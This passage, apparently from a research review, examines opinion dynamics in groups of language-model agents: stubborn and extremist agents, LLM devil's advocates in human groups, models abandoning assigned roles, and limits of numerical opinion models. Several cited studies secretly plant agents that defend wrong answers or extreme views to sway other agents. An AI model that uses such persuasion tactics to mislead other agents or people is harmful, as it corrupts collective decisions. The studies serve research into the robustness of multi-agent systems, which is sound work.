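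Up to 10% of the agents were stubborn and always gave the claim a probability of 95%. They moved the population's average by at most 15 percentage points. By comparison, if the other agents had started at 50% and moved halfway toward every neighbour they heard, they would have reached about 85%. The stubborn agents had a much larger effect on how often populations reached consensus.

| Model | Consensus without stubborn agents | Consensus with 10% stubborn agents |
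|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |

Part of this drop may come from how consensus was measured. Dhayalkar counted a population as being in consensus if the standard deviation of its estimates was below 12 points. Suppose 90% of agents agree exactly on 45% and the stubborn 10% stay at 95%. The standard deviation of the whole population is then 15 points, so it fails the test even though no ordinary agent has been influenced. If the measure includes the stubborn agents, a lower consensus rate need not mean that the others disagree more. The test for polarisation, by contrast, requires more than 20% of agents on each side, so a stubborn 10% can't produce polarisation unless others join them.

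The populations' averages depended mainly on each model's own drift, which is similar to the pull toward a model prior. If the average rises 2 points each round, a population that starts at 30% reaches 90% after 30 rounds, whatever network connects its agents. This drift led four of the eight models to settle on false claims. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B drifted upward on both true and false claims. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B settled on the false claims in 83% and 88% of runs. Groups of twelve real agents behaved similarly, with final averages on false claims of 73% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 14% for Llama.

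This drift doesn't come from agreement, so breaking up agreement probably would not stop it. But the experiment did not test whether skeptics could have kept a population from believing a falsehood, because the stubborn agents always supported the claim, even when it was false. The wording of messages had more influence than the stubborn agents did. The average for Qwen2.5-3B ended at 30% when agents phrased their estimates assertively and at 61% when they hedged.

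Dhayalkar also found that between 5% and 24% of updates moved away from the peer's estimate, which seems to contradict Yang's finding that models move toward their neighbours. Many of these updates may not be reactions to the peer. For example, an agent at 50% might rise to 60% if asked again alone, but only to 55% after reading a peer's estimate of 20%. Its answer moved away from the peer's estimate, but is still lower than it would have been without the peer. A stricter count includes only updates that left the range between the two estimates and went against the model's drift when alone. In seven of the models, these made up 4% to 13% of updates, so there may be some repulsion, but it is not the usual response.

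### Extremists who never yield

By contrast, a few stubborn agents appear to have a very large influence in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed five extremists among 104 agents, each connected to about six others, and had them discuss a congressional election. They instructed the extremists to hold ratings of 1 or 7 on seven-point scales and never to change their views. The other agents had ordinary personas and kept a diary of their beliefs. The table shows how far the average rating moved toward the extremists' ratings on six questions, and how many agents ended with ratings near an end of the scale (1, 2, 6 or 7).

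| Model | Shift after one round | Final shift | Agents near an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 42% |

The extremists' own ratings account for only 0.2 points of each shift. The Claude agents first moved almost as far as the others and then moved most of the way back, with the largest drop in the second round. This difference between the models would not have appeared in a study that stopped after one round.

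However, Chen and colleagues measured the shift relative to a survey taken before the discussion. They did not run the same discussion without extremists, so the scenario and the repeated questioning may have caused part of the shift. Dhayalkar estimated the stubborn agents' effect by comparing populations with and without them. Some of the populations without stubborn agents also moved far from their starting point.

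The missing control matters more in a second scenario, about a financial crisis. Ordinary DeepSeek agents moved by 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. A single extremist may be enough, because its messages spread through the network to everyone. But the shifts would also be similar if they came mostly from the description of the crisis. In a third scenario, about an epidemic, average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to 2.3. Language models are unlikely to turn against vaccines on their own, so the extremists' messages probably contributed to that fall.

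A stubborn extremist can also moderate a group's average if the group leans the other way and does not follow the extremist too far. The agents in the election scenario began on the opposite side of the midpoint from the extremists on all six questions, with averages 1.09 points from the midpoint overall. The GPT-5.5 averages crossed the midpoint on every question and ended 1.69 points away. The Claude averages moved less and ended closer to neutral, 0.49 points away. Individual agents could still be extreme, and 42% of the Claude agents ended near one end of a scale.

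Chen and colleagues included a control in a different experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Adding agents that always defect lowered the cooperation rate of GPT-5.5 populations from 95% to 83%. If there were again five defectors among 104 agents, their own moves would explain a drop to about 91%, and the rest came from other agents cooperating less. DeepSeek populations earned over 30% less per move with the defectors than without them. This is fairly direct evidence that a few inflexible agents can make a group do worse, though these agents followed a selfish strategy rather than opposing whatever the others did.

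### The missing test of extremity

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that varied the share of contrarians in a group of language models and measured how extreme the group became. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) varies the share of agents committed to one of two words to find the share at which the population switches words, but neither word is more extreme than the other.

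The closest result with language models is from Bin Tareaf, whose simulations varied the personality traits of 100 agents. Populations with high agreeableness, a trait that makes people cooperative and reluctant to argue, ended up 0.21 points more extreme than the baseline on a scale from 0 to 3, and their opinions varied less. Only 25 of their 598 replies went to agents on the other side of the issue, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline. Many pairs of agents still disagreed, so a lack of opponents doesn't fully explain the difference.

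Extremity in populations with low agreeableness was 0.10 higher than the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. If disagreement moderates groups, it should have been lower. High neuroticism raised extremity by 0.23, but those populations split into two camps of nearly equal size. The traits may also have changed the opinions agents would have given alone, so the results do not isolate the effect of arguing with one another.

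*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) provides a more direct comparison for human discussion. It measured how far participants' opinions were from neutral before and after they talked, again on a scale from 0 to 3. The average distance rose by 0.32 in groups whose members were all on the same side, and by 0.04 in groups with members on both sides, which is not clearly different from zero. Opponents seem to have prevented the drift toward extremes, but they sincerely held their views, and the comparison does not show how many opponents a group needs.

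A group may become more moderate without a dissenting agent. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), adding a language model with neutral instructions to like-minded groups moved their ratings toward the middle. Unlike a contrarian, a neutral member would stop shifting the group's ratings once they had become moderate.

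## Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

In human discussions, the opponents who seemed to prevent drift toward extremes believed what they argued. People may discount objections from a devil's advocate who they know is only playing a role. To test whether sincerity matters, experimenters have to keep the arguments the same and change only whether the dissenter believes them.

### The same script with and without conviction

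The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere with assigned dissent in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, four people sat at computers behind partitions and discussed how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose among eight brackets, from at most $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone initially chose less than $150,000. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

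Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter generally listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position.

Under persuasive arguments theory, this defensive thinking could cancel an advocate's effect. Suppose a participant knows three reasons for low compensation and one for high, a balance of two in favour of low. A dissenter's two new arguments for high compensation bring the balance to zero. If the participant then thinks of two more reasons for low compensation, the balance returns to two. This is a conjecture, because Nemeth's comparison covers participants' thoughts, not the sums they favoured.

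The later experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate does better when the others know the advocate's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same comments in every group with a dissenter. In one condition, the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had openly assigned the accomplice the role of devil's advocate, and the others either did not know the accomplice's own view, knew that it opposed the script, or knew that it matched the script. Each participant then proposed as many solutions as possible.

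Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference, whatever the others knew about the advocate's opinion. Most surprisingly, being asked to argue a position removed the benefit even when everyone knew the advocate believed it. Nemeth argues that people engage differently with someone playing a part, since there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

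*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt et al., 2002) compared the two kinds of dissent among 201 employees and managers. It tested whether groups of three look mainly for information that supports the option they already favour. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used the devil's advocacy technique. Real disagreement prevented the one-sided search more effectively than devil's advocacy did, partly through its effect on members' confidence. Agents in the CODA model grow more confident when they agree, so sincere dissent may act on a similar mechanism. However, the sincere dissenters could bring their own arguments, so the experiment isolates sincerity less cleanly than Nemeth's scripts do.

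Assigned dissent still seems better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. This fits the other results, because a devil's advocate can improve on unanimity and still help less than a sincere opponent.

Sincere dissenters may also know something the others don't. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the relevant facts, and nobody could identify the best candidate from those alone. Dissent in members' initial preferences helped groups decide well. In such a task, members who prefer different candidates have often seen different facts, and defending their preferences gives them a reason to mention those facts. A devil's advocate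 who has read the same briefing as everyone else has no new facts to add.

### Language models as advocates among people

One reason people dislike playing devil's advocate is that it puts their standing in the group at risk, and a language model can take over the role without that risk. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model in this role with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone, then saw the prediction of a separate AI model that was right only a little more than half the time, and discussed the case before a final majority vote.

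In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It argued against either the AI model's prediction or the majority's initial prediction, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied to members throughout the discussion. Only the version that argued against the AI model throughout raised accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), which is at most about 7 percentage points. Because all four versions were compared with the same control group, one result of this strength could be due to chance.

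Arguing against the majority, the usual role of a devil's advocate, had no significant effect on accuracy in either version. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the model's arguments were not convincing enough. Some participants complained that it repeated itself, and one suggested ignoring it. The model was GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, so this null result may not hold for them.

Groups whose advocate kept arguing against the AI model had the highest accuracy, but their members gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to the information they got from their teammates. Studies that measure how satisfied people are with an advocate may therefore be a poor guide to whether the advocate improves accuracy.

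Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied groups in which one member has a reason to keep quiet. They split 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior believed that part of their own pay depended on the seniors. The seniors' background information favoured a safe option, while the junior's favoured a risky one. Each group held two discussions, and in one of them GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

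On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 without the AI to 5.55 with it, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety (the feeling that one can disagree without suffering for it) and mental workload did not change significantly.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report on 96 people in 24 groups. Half of the groups had the same kind of advocate as before. In the other half, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors' psychological safety has the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers, which suggests that the larger study includes the earlier groups. Its results for the plain advocate are therefore probably not an independent confirmation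 of the earlier results.

With the plain advocate, juniors were 1.17 points more satisfied with the outcome than without any AI, but they felt no safer. When the AI relayed their objections, their sense of safety fell by 1.40 points and they felt more marginalised. These estimates rest on only 12 juniors in each AI condition. Across the experiment, about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors preferred, so the advocate seems to have improved juniors' satisfaction more than it changed decisions.

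The relay is like Nemeth's experiment in reverse. A junior sincerely held the objection, but it reached the seniors as another counterargument from an AI assigned to produce them. Some seniors said they had ignored the AI's messages or given them less weight because they didn't come from a person. Hiding a dissenter's identity protects them, but it also keeps the group from knowing that one of its members believes the argument.

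The largest gain in accuracy came from an AI that could summarise the discussion and encourage a quiet member as well as play devil's advocate. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 414 people in 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates, again with the relevant facts divided among the members. GPT-5 followed the chat and, like the Catfish Agent, objected only when it judged that the group was agreeing too quickly. It did not have the correct answer.

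The share of groups in which all three members chose the right candidate rose from 33% to 57%. The figure was the same whether the AI wrote to each member privately or to the whole group. Every group that had the devil's advocate also received summaries and encouragement, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the objections contributed. Groups with the AI were also more likely to vote unanimously, so objections during a discussion can occur alongside more consensus at the end. Since a 2–1 vote for the right candidate counted as a failure, part of the gain may come from groups in which two members were already right and persuaded the third.

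Those four studies did not measure extremity. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, tested group polarisation directly, though with only 16 students in four groups. Each group discussed two Dutch climate policies for 15 minutes each, with a different AI for each policy. One AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The other compared the discussion with profiles built from a survey of over 12,000 people, picked a missing perspective, and raised objections from it with supporting evidence. Its arguments came from real people's opinions, although the AI was playing a role.

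Most groups became more moderate on average when the AI raised missing perspectives, while two of the four groups whose AI looked for common ground moved further in the direction they already leaned. Fewer individuals became more extreme when they heard missing perspectives, but about as many moved against their group's leaning in both conditions, so the objections seem to have kept people where they were rather than persuaded them. Students also thought the AI that raised missing perspectives did more to balance the arguments (5.17 against 3.98) and, by a smaller margin, to reduce pressure from the group (4.50 against 3.86). These results are consistent with the idea that one-sided arguments cause the drift and a dissenter supplies the missing ones.

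The evidence is weak, however, because the two conditions differ by only one or two groups. No group held a discussion without an AI, so the search for common ground may have pushed groups toward more extreme answers while the objections had little effect on them. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive.

### Whether a model keeps arguing when the facts are against it

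Using a language model as a devil's advocate assumes that it will argue as instructed. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tests this assumption in a system that assesses political statements. A critical advocate looks for a statement's weaknesses, a charitable advocate looks for its legitimate core, and a balanced one takes no side. Each receives a fact-check report on the statement. Another model, Mistral Large, then reads each assessment and decides which role it fits.

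Over five runs with each of 30 statements, the critical advocate (Gemini 2.5 Flash) kept to its role 80% of the time, and the charitable advocate (Claude Sonnet 4.6) only 10%. The instructions may explain part of this gap, which otherwise looks like a strong preference for criticism. They told the advocates that fact-check results always take priority over their roles, which works against a charitable advocate whenever a statement does badly in the fact check. When Dietrich then asked for a valid core or an understandable intention even in statements that the fact check contradicted, Claude kept to its role 39% of the time. In a separate test of the critical role, Gemini kept to it in about 52% of runs.

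The table breaks these two later tests down by the score that each advocate gave the statement for factual quality.

| Factual quality | Charitable advocate in role | Critical advocate in role |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (worst) | no cases | 100% of 22 runs |
| −1 (distorted) | 0% of 75 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 51% of 35 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 100% of 40 | 0% of 32 |
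| +2 (verified) | no cases | 0% of 22 |

Dietrich sees an asymmetry at −1, where the charitable advocate never kept to its role and the critical one usually did. He compares it to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. But at −1 the facts count against the statement, which helps the critical advocate and hinders the charitable one. A fair comparison tests each advocate where the facts hinder it, at −1 for the charitable one and at +1 or +2 for the critical one. In those cases, both kept to their roles 0% of the time. The claimed asymmetry disappears, and the results show only that neither model argued against what it took to be the facts.

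The advocates often went further and changed sides. Gemini, writing as a critic, defended the statement in all 54 runs with a positive score. In the 75 runs with a score of −1, Claude was assigned to write a charitable assessment but wrote a critical one 57 times and a neutral one 18 times.

A devil's advocate that behaved like this would soon join a group that had agreed on a true claim, so it would rarely lead the group away from a right answer. But it would not reduce overconfidence, because it would add to the agreement, whereas a CODA contrarian would keep objecting.

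The behaviour is more damaging when the advocate's own model makes the same error as the group, because the advocate would then believe that the facts support the group and would again fail to object. An advocate that runs on the same model as the group is therefore least likely to keep to its role when the group most needs an objection. A different model or a separate source of facts would give it a better chance.

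These results may overstate how readily models abandon a role. The advocates scored the statements themselves, and a model that has just written a hostile assessment will probably also give a low score. The revised prompt still contained the rule about the priority of facts, so a model told to argue regardless of them might keep to its role longer. The results also depend on the model. Mistral Large kept to the charitable role in 67% of runs on the English statements, and in 31% of those where it scored the statement −1. Mistral also did the classifying, so it was judging its own texts here. When it abandoned the role, it usually became neutral, whereas Claude usually changed sides.

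### Disagreement between different models

Different models can disagree without being told to, which is the closest that language-model agents come to sincere dissent. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) examined how much disagreement a mix of models produces on policy questions with no correct answer. Three agents each argued for one of three policies. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the policies without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator was told to judge from a particular point of view, such as security, simplicity or risk tolerance, so its dissent was partly assigned.

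In one condition, every agent ran on Mistral-7B. In the other, the seven evaluators ran on seven different small models. Sela measured how far first choices were concentrated on one policy. If the most popular policy gets v of the seven votes, the concentration is

(v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

This measure is 100% when all seven agree and 14% when the leading policy has three votes, the fewest possible. (The paper's formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but its listed values match the unrounded version.) The table also converts the averages back into votes.

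| | One model (25 runs) | Different models (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Average votes for the leading policy | 5.6 of 7 | 4.5 of 7 |
| Overall winner | Family support in all 25 | Family support in 32 |
| Housing: concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| Average votes for the leading policy | 4.5 of 7 | 3.4 of 7 |
| Overall winner | Public housing in 23 | Rent control in 15, public housing in 12 |

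Using different models thus took about one vote away from the leading policy in each scenario. This hardly ever changed the decision in the child-welfare scenario, where nearly every model preferred intensive family support, the most generous of the three options.

Random voting also lowers concentration, so low concentration alone does not show that the disagreement is informative. If all seven evaluators had voted at random, the leading policy would have received 3.7 votes on average, for a concentration of 29%. The mixed groups in the housing scenario had even lower concentration. A better test is whether each evaluator prefers the same policy when the procedure is repeated. With random voting, an evaluator's most frequent choice would come up in roughly 40% of the 35 runs. The pragmatic evaluator chose public housing in 91% of them, and the evaluators who stood for performance and for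 tolerance of risk each chose deregulation in 74%. Only the evaluator who preferred simple solutions was close to random, at 49%. Most of the disagreement about housing was therefore systematic, and concentration could fall below the random level because the evaluators consistently preferred different policies.

It is less clear what the disagreement is about. Sela always paired each point of view with the same model, chosen because its answers contained many words typical of that view, so the votes may reflect the assigned values, the models' own habits or both. Three evaluators had the same instruction to put security first but ran on different models. In the child-welfare scenario, one of them consistently voted for established methods, while another often shifted to arguing about performance. Differences between models clearly mattered there, but they may not help a policymaker understand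 security. The comparison also used only one model for its uniform groups, and another model might have produced more varied votes.

Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned values. In both scenarios, pairs of viewpoints that should in theory conflict produced informative disagreement in 34.3% of cases, meaning that the two sides disagreed and both reasoned from their own values. GPT-5.2's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74 and 0.88, so the result does not depend on one judge. Sela acknowledges that both judges may still have scored evaluators higher for using the typical vocabulary of their role.

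When a question has a right answer, disagreement between models carries some information. The lone dissenters that He and colleagues counted were right often enough to make a disagreement worth checking.

Disagreement between models can also disappear once they talk. In an earlier version of Sela's system, evaluators read summaries of one another's criticisms before voting again. Many then switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised, typically one that no evaluator had supported at first. In another version, a single relevant counterargument was enough to unsettle their positions. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position entirely or give it up entirely. The mixed groups in the main experiment kept their disagreement because the evaluators never read one another's answers. That experiment therefore does not show whether such dissent would moderate a group during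 a discussion.

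## Where text breaks the analogy

In a numerical model, opinions are A or B, or numbers on a line, and a rule determines how a contrarian's opinion changes. A devil's advocate in a written debate has to choose an answer to defend and give reasons for it, and its effect depends on how the other agents judge those reasons. The table covers six assumptions behind the numerical models, though no single model makes all of them. "The contrarian result" here refers to the finding that contrarians make the other agents' opinions less extreme.

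| Assumption in the models | What replaces it in a written debate | Does the contrarian result survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Every opinion has an opposite | Several alternatives, from which the dissenter chooses | Yes for certainty, but the right answer may lose support too |
| Averaging keeps opinions inside their starting range | Some groups leave the range | In part: the dissenter offsets the drift but does not remove its cause |
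| Influence has a fixed weight | Weight varies with the length and style of the message and with the question | Probably, but nobody can calculate its size in advance |
| A message consists of a position | It also contains reasons and wording | Possibly, but the agents' answers may not show it |
| Contrarians look like everyone else | A label can give the advocate away | Only as far as the others don't discount its objections |
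| Large populations regroup at random | A few agents, often copies of one model, share a transcript | The critical share of contrarians does not carry over |

### When an answer has no opposite

If there are only two options, arguing against A means arguing for B, so a contrarian who opposes a wrong majority always supports the right option. With more options, modellers need an extra rule to decide which one a contrarian supports. In *A Three-state Opinion Formation Model for Financial Markets* (2019), contrarian traders usually join whichever of three states has the fewest traders in the whole market. They choose at random if two or all three states tie for fewest.

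The market rule can lead to odd choices in a debate. Suppose five agents discuss why a factory's output has fallen. The possible causes are a faulty machine, poor raw material, a staff shortage and an error in measuring the output. Four agents blame the machine and one blames the material. Under the market rule, a dissenter would defend the staff shortage or the measuring error because nobody else does. If the question came without a list of causes, the rule would not work, since every cause that nobody has thought of also has no supporters.

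A dissenter's effect depends heavily on which claim it defends. Suppose an agent gives the four causes probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%. It assumes, as in the CODA model, that others are right 70% of the time, and also that their mistakes fall equally on the three wrong causes. A message in favour of one cause then makes that cause seven times as likely relative to each of the others (0.7/0.1). The dissenter might instead argue only that the machine is not to blame, without naming another cause. If the agent assumes that such claims are also right 70% of the time, it multiplies the odds that the machine is to blame by 0.3/0.7.

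| The dissenter | Machine | Material | Staff | Measuring error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not spoken yet | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Defends the material | 37% | 55% | 5% | 3% |
| Defends the staff shortage | 44% | 9% | 44% | 3% |
| Defends the measuring error | 54% | 12% | 8% | 27% |
| Only argues against the machine | 50% | 25% | 17% | 8% |

Every version of the dissent makes the agent less sure that the machine is the cause, so dissent still moderates confidence in the leading answer. But if the true cause is the staff shortage, a dissenter who argues for the material or the measuring error is right to oppose the majority and still makes the true cause look less likely. This can't happen with two options. A dissenter with no idea of the true cause is safest arguing only against the machine, because that raises the probability of all three alternatives in proportion.

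Moderation may also be short-lived. If the dissenter argues a second time that the material is the cause, and the agent counts this as new evidence, as CODA agents do, the agent becomes 90% sure that the material is the cause. A stubborn dissenter would then have replaced one confident answer with another. A contrarian would have to notice that the leading answer had changed and switch, either back to the machine or to a third cause.

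### Groups that leave their starting range

Averaging cannot take a group beyond its most extreme member, and neither can the Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tested whether language models stay within this limit. Three agents read a patient's symptoms, named the five most likely diseases from a list of 42 and gave each a probability. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own last answer and that of one neighbour, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times with each of three models.

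In one run, all three Llama agents started out about 60% sure of COVID, the correct diagnosis, and the probability climbed to 93%. To account for such cases, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden anchor b, an internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion x. With one neighbour j, agent i changes its opinion by

Δx_i = α(x_j − x_i) + β_i(b_i − x_i)

Here α is the pull of the neighbour and β_i the pull of the anchor. This is DeGroot's rule if β_i is zero, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model if the anchor is the agent's own starting opinion. If β is 0.34, about the average they estimated, and the anchor is at 95%, agents who all start at 60% move to 72%, 80%, 85%, 88% and 91% over five rounds, even though no agent ever disagrees with its neighbour.

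To test whether the anchors were just fitting noise, the researchers estimated them from two runs of a case and used them to predict the changes in the third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average change.

| Model | Runs that left the range by over 10 points | Score with anchors | Best score with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.44 | 0.05 |
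| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | −0.94 | 0.13 |

The anchors pulled about equally hard in all three models but were in different places. Llama's usually lay well outside the starting range, while those of the other two models were close to it, so averaging described those two about as well or better. The 10-point threshold matters, because with a 2-point margin all three models left the range in about three quarters of runs. Leaving the range did not make Llama more accurate, as its groups favoured the correct disease at the end in 43% of runs, against 57% for the other two.

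Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor from the agents' answers. They compared it only with averaging rules, and the COVID run would look much the same if agents reinforced one another by adding their log-odds, as in one version of CODA. They also ran no control in which a lone agent reconsidered its answer five times. The experiment shows that averaging alone can't explain Llama's answers, but it doesn't identify what pushes them outward.

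Under reinforcement, a minority of opponents usually only delays the others' certainty, but with an anchor its effect can last. Suppose α and β are equal, an agent's anchor is at 95%, and its neighbour is a dissenter that stays at 10%. The agent settles halfway between them, at 52.5%. A second agent with the same anchor, which reads only the first agent, settles at about 74%. Both would return to 95% if the dissenter stopped writing, because nothing it wrote changed their anchors.

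### Influence without a fixed weight

In DeGroot's model, the weights determine where a group will end up, even one with a dissenter. Yazici and colleagues tried to give language models such weights by writing them into the prompt. They told some of their 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents to put 80% of the weight on their own previous opinion and others to put 60%, and told all of them to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. After 80 rounds, they compared the agents' opinions with the forecast from DeGroot's model, an average of the starting opinions that gives more weight to agents in central positions.

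The forecast's typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. With opinions grouped as for, neutral or against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

The size of the error is also evidence of drift. The researchers drew the starting stances at random, so the average over 20 agents would usually fall within about 0.1 of the midpoint, and DeGroot's model would have predicted a nearly neutral outcome almost every time. The actual outcomes differed from these predictions by 0.32, so agents typically ended about 0.3 from neutral, more than halfway to one end of the scale. In further runs with lopsided starts, the agents leaned against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, and groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it.

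The instructions did have an effect, since removing the numerical weights from the prompts doubled the final spread of opinions, from 0.083 to 0.165. The time disagreement took to halve also matched the theoretical value of ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds, which is 6.6 rounds if λ₂ is 0.9. An experimenter can therefore tell agents to give a dissenter a fifth of their attention, and may be able to predict how fast their opinions will settle, but cannot calculate where those opinions will end up.

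The weight of a message also depends on how its author writes. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent decide after reading five peers' answers. They secretly told some peers to defend a particular wrong answer. Part of the test came from BBQ, a set of short stories with questions that invite stereotyped answers. Some stories contain the evidence needed to answer, while in others the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy when all agents ran on Qwen2.5 14B.

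| Questions | One opponent, one sentence | One opponent, three paragraphs | Two opponents, one sentence each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, evidence given | 81.4% | 71.9% | 65.1% |
| BBQ race and ethnicity, evidence given | 91.4% | 81.2% | 73.4% |
| BBQ gender, evidence missing | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 42.8% | 42.5% | 40.8% |

On stories with evidence, a single opponent who wrote three paragraphs did more than half as much damage as a second opponent would have done. Elsewhere, length made almost no difference. The longer arguments on the gender stories had about 250 words instead of 50, so they could have contained more claims as well as more padding, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

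Style worked differently. Ko and colleagues told three opponents to stress their own expertise, to argue from logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. With the 14B model, expertise and logic lowered accuracy on all groups of MMLU-Pro questions compared with a neutral style. All three styles lowered it by up to 7 points on BBQ stories where evidence was missing, but not where evidence was given. Rhetoric did not mislead the 7B model any further, and that model sometimes did slightly better. These models are older, and the effect sizes may not hold for current ones. But an opponent's weight depended on its prose, the model reading it and the question, so a single entry in a table of weights can't represent it.

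### More in a message than a position

CODA agents see only each other's choices. In language-model debates, an agent's reasons usually influence its peers more than its choice does. Batra and colleagues showed agents a disagreeing peer's answer without its reasoning, or its reasoning without the final answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning also had more influence than the answer alone on Gemma-4-E4B. A dissenter that only announces a different choice, as a CODA contrarian does, would lose most of its influence in such a debate.

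An agent may also copy a peer's wording without adopting its position. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, looked for this in groups of 50 Llama 3.2 agents, which gave ratings from −2 to +2 and explained them. Most agents started between −1 and +1 and could move at most one point per round. Up to ten stubborn agents always gave +2 but wrote a new explanation each time. The table shows how much the other agents' average rating rose in ten rounds. That average started near 0, so it could rise by at most about 2.

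| Stubborn agents | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action | Friedkin–Johnsen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

On three of the four topics, agents moved toward +2 even without any stubborn agents, so part of each rise comes from the language model's own leaning. Berjawi and colleagues chose to have agents in the Friedkin–Johnsen model keep half their weight on their starting opinion, and the comparison with that model depends on this choice. If the agents gave no weight to their starting opinion, they would all eventually reach +2 under the same formula.

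Berjawi and colleagues compared the wording of the agents' explanations by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar the ordinary agents' explanations were to those of the stubborn agents. Similarity rose with the number of stubborn agents. With four or six of them, the wording had already become much more alike, while ratings had moved only moderately. The researchers conclude that an observer who read only the text would overestimate how much the agents agreed.

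The evidence for this gap is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With four stubborn agents, ratings on vaccines and immigration had already moved about three quarters of the way to +2, which is more than a moderate shift. Similarity of wording and movement on a rating scale are measured in different units, so it's unclear what it means for one to converge more than the other. The baseline is also puzzling, because the paper reports low similarity for groups without stubborn agents, which had no stubborn agents' explanations to compare with.

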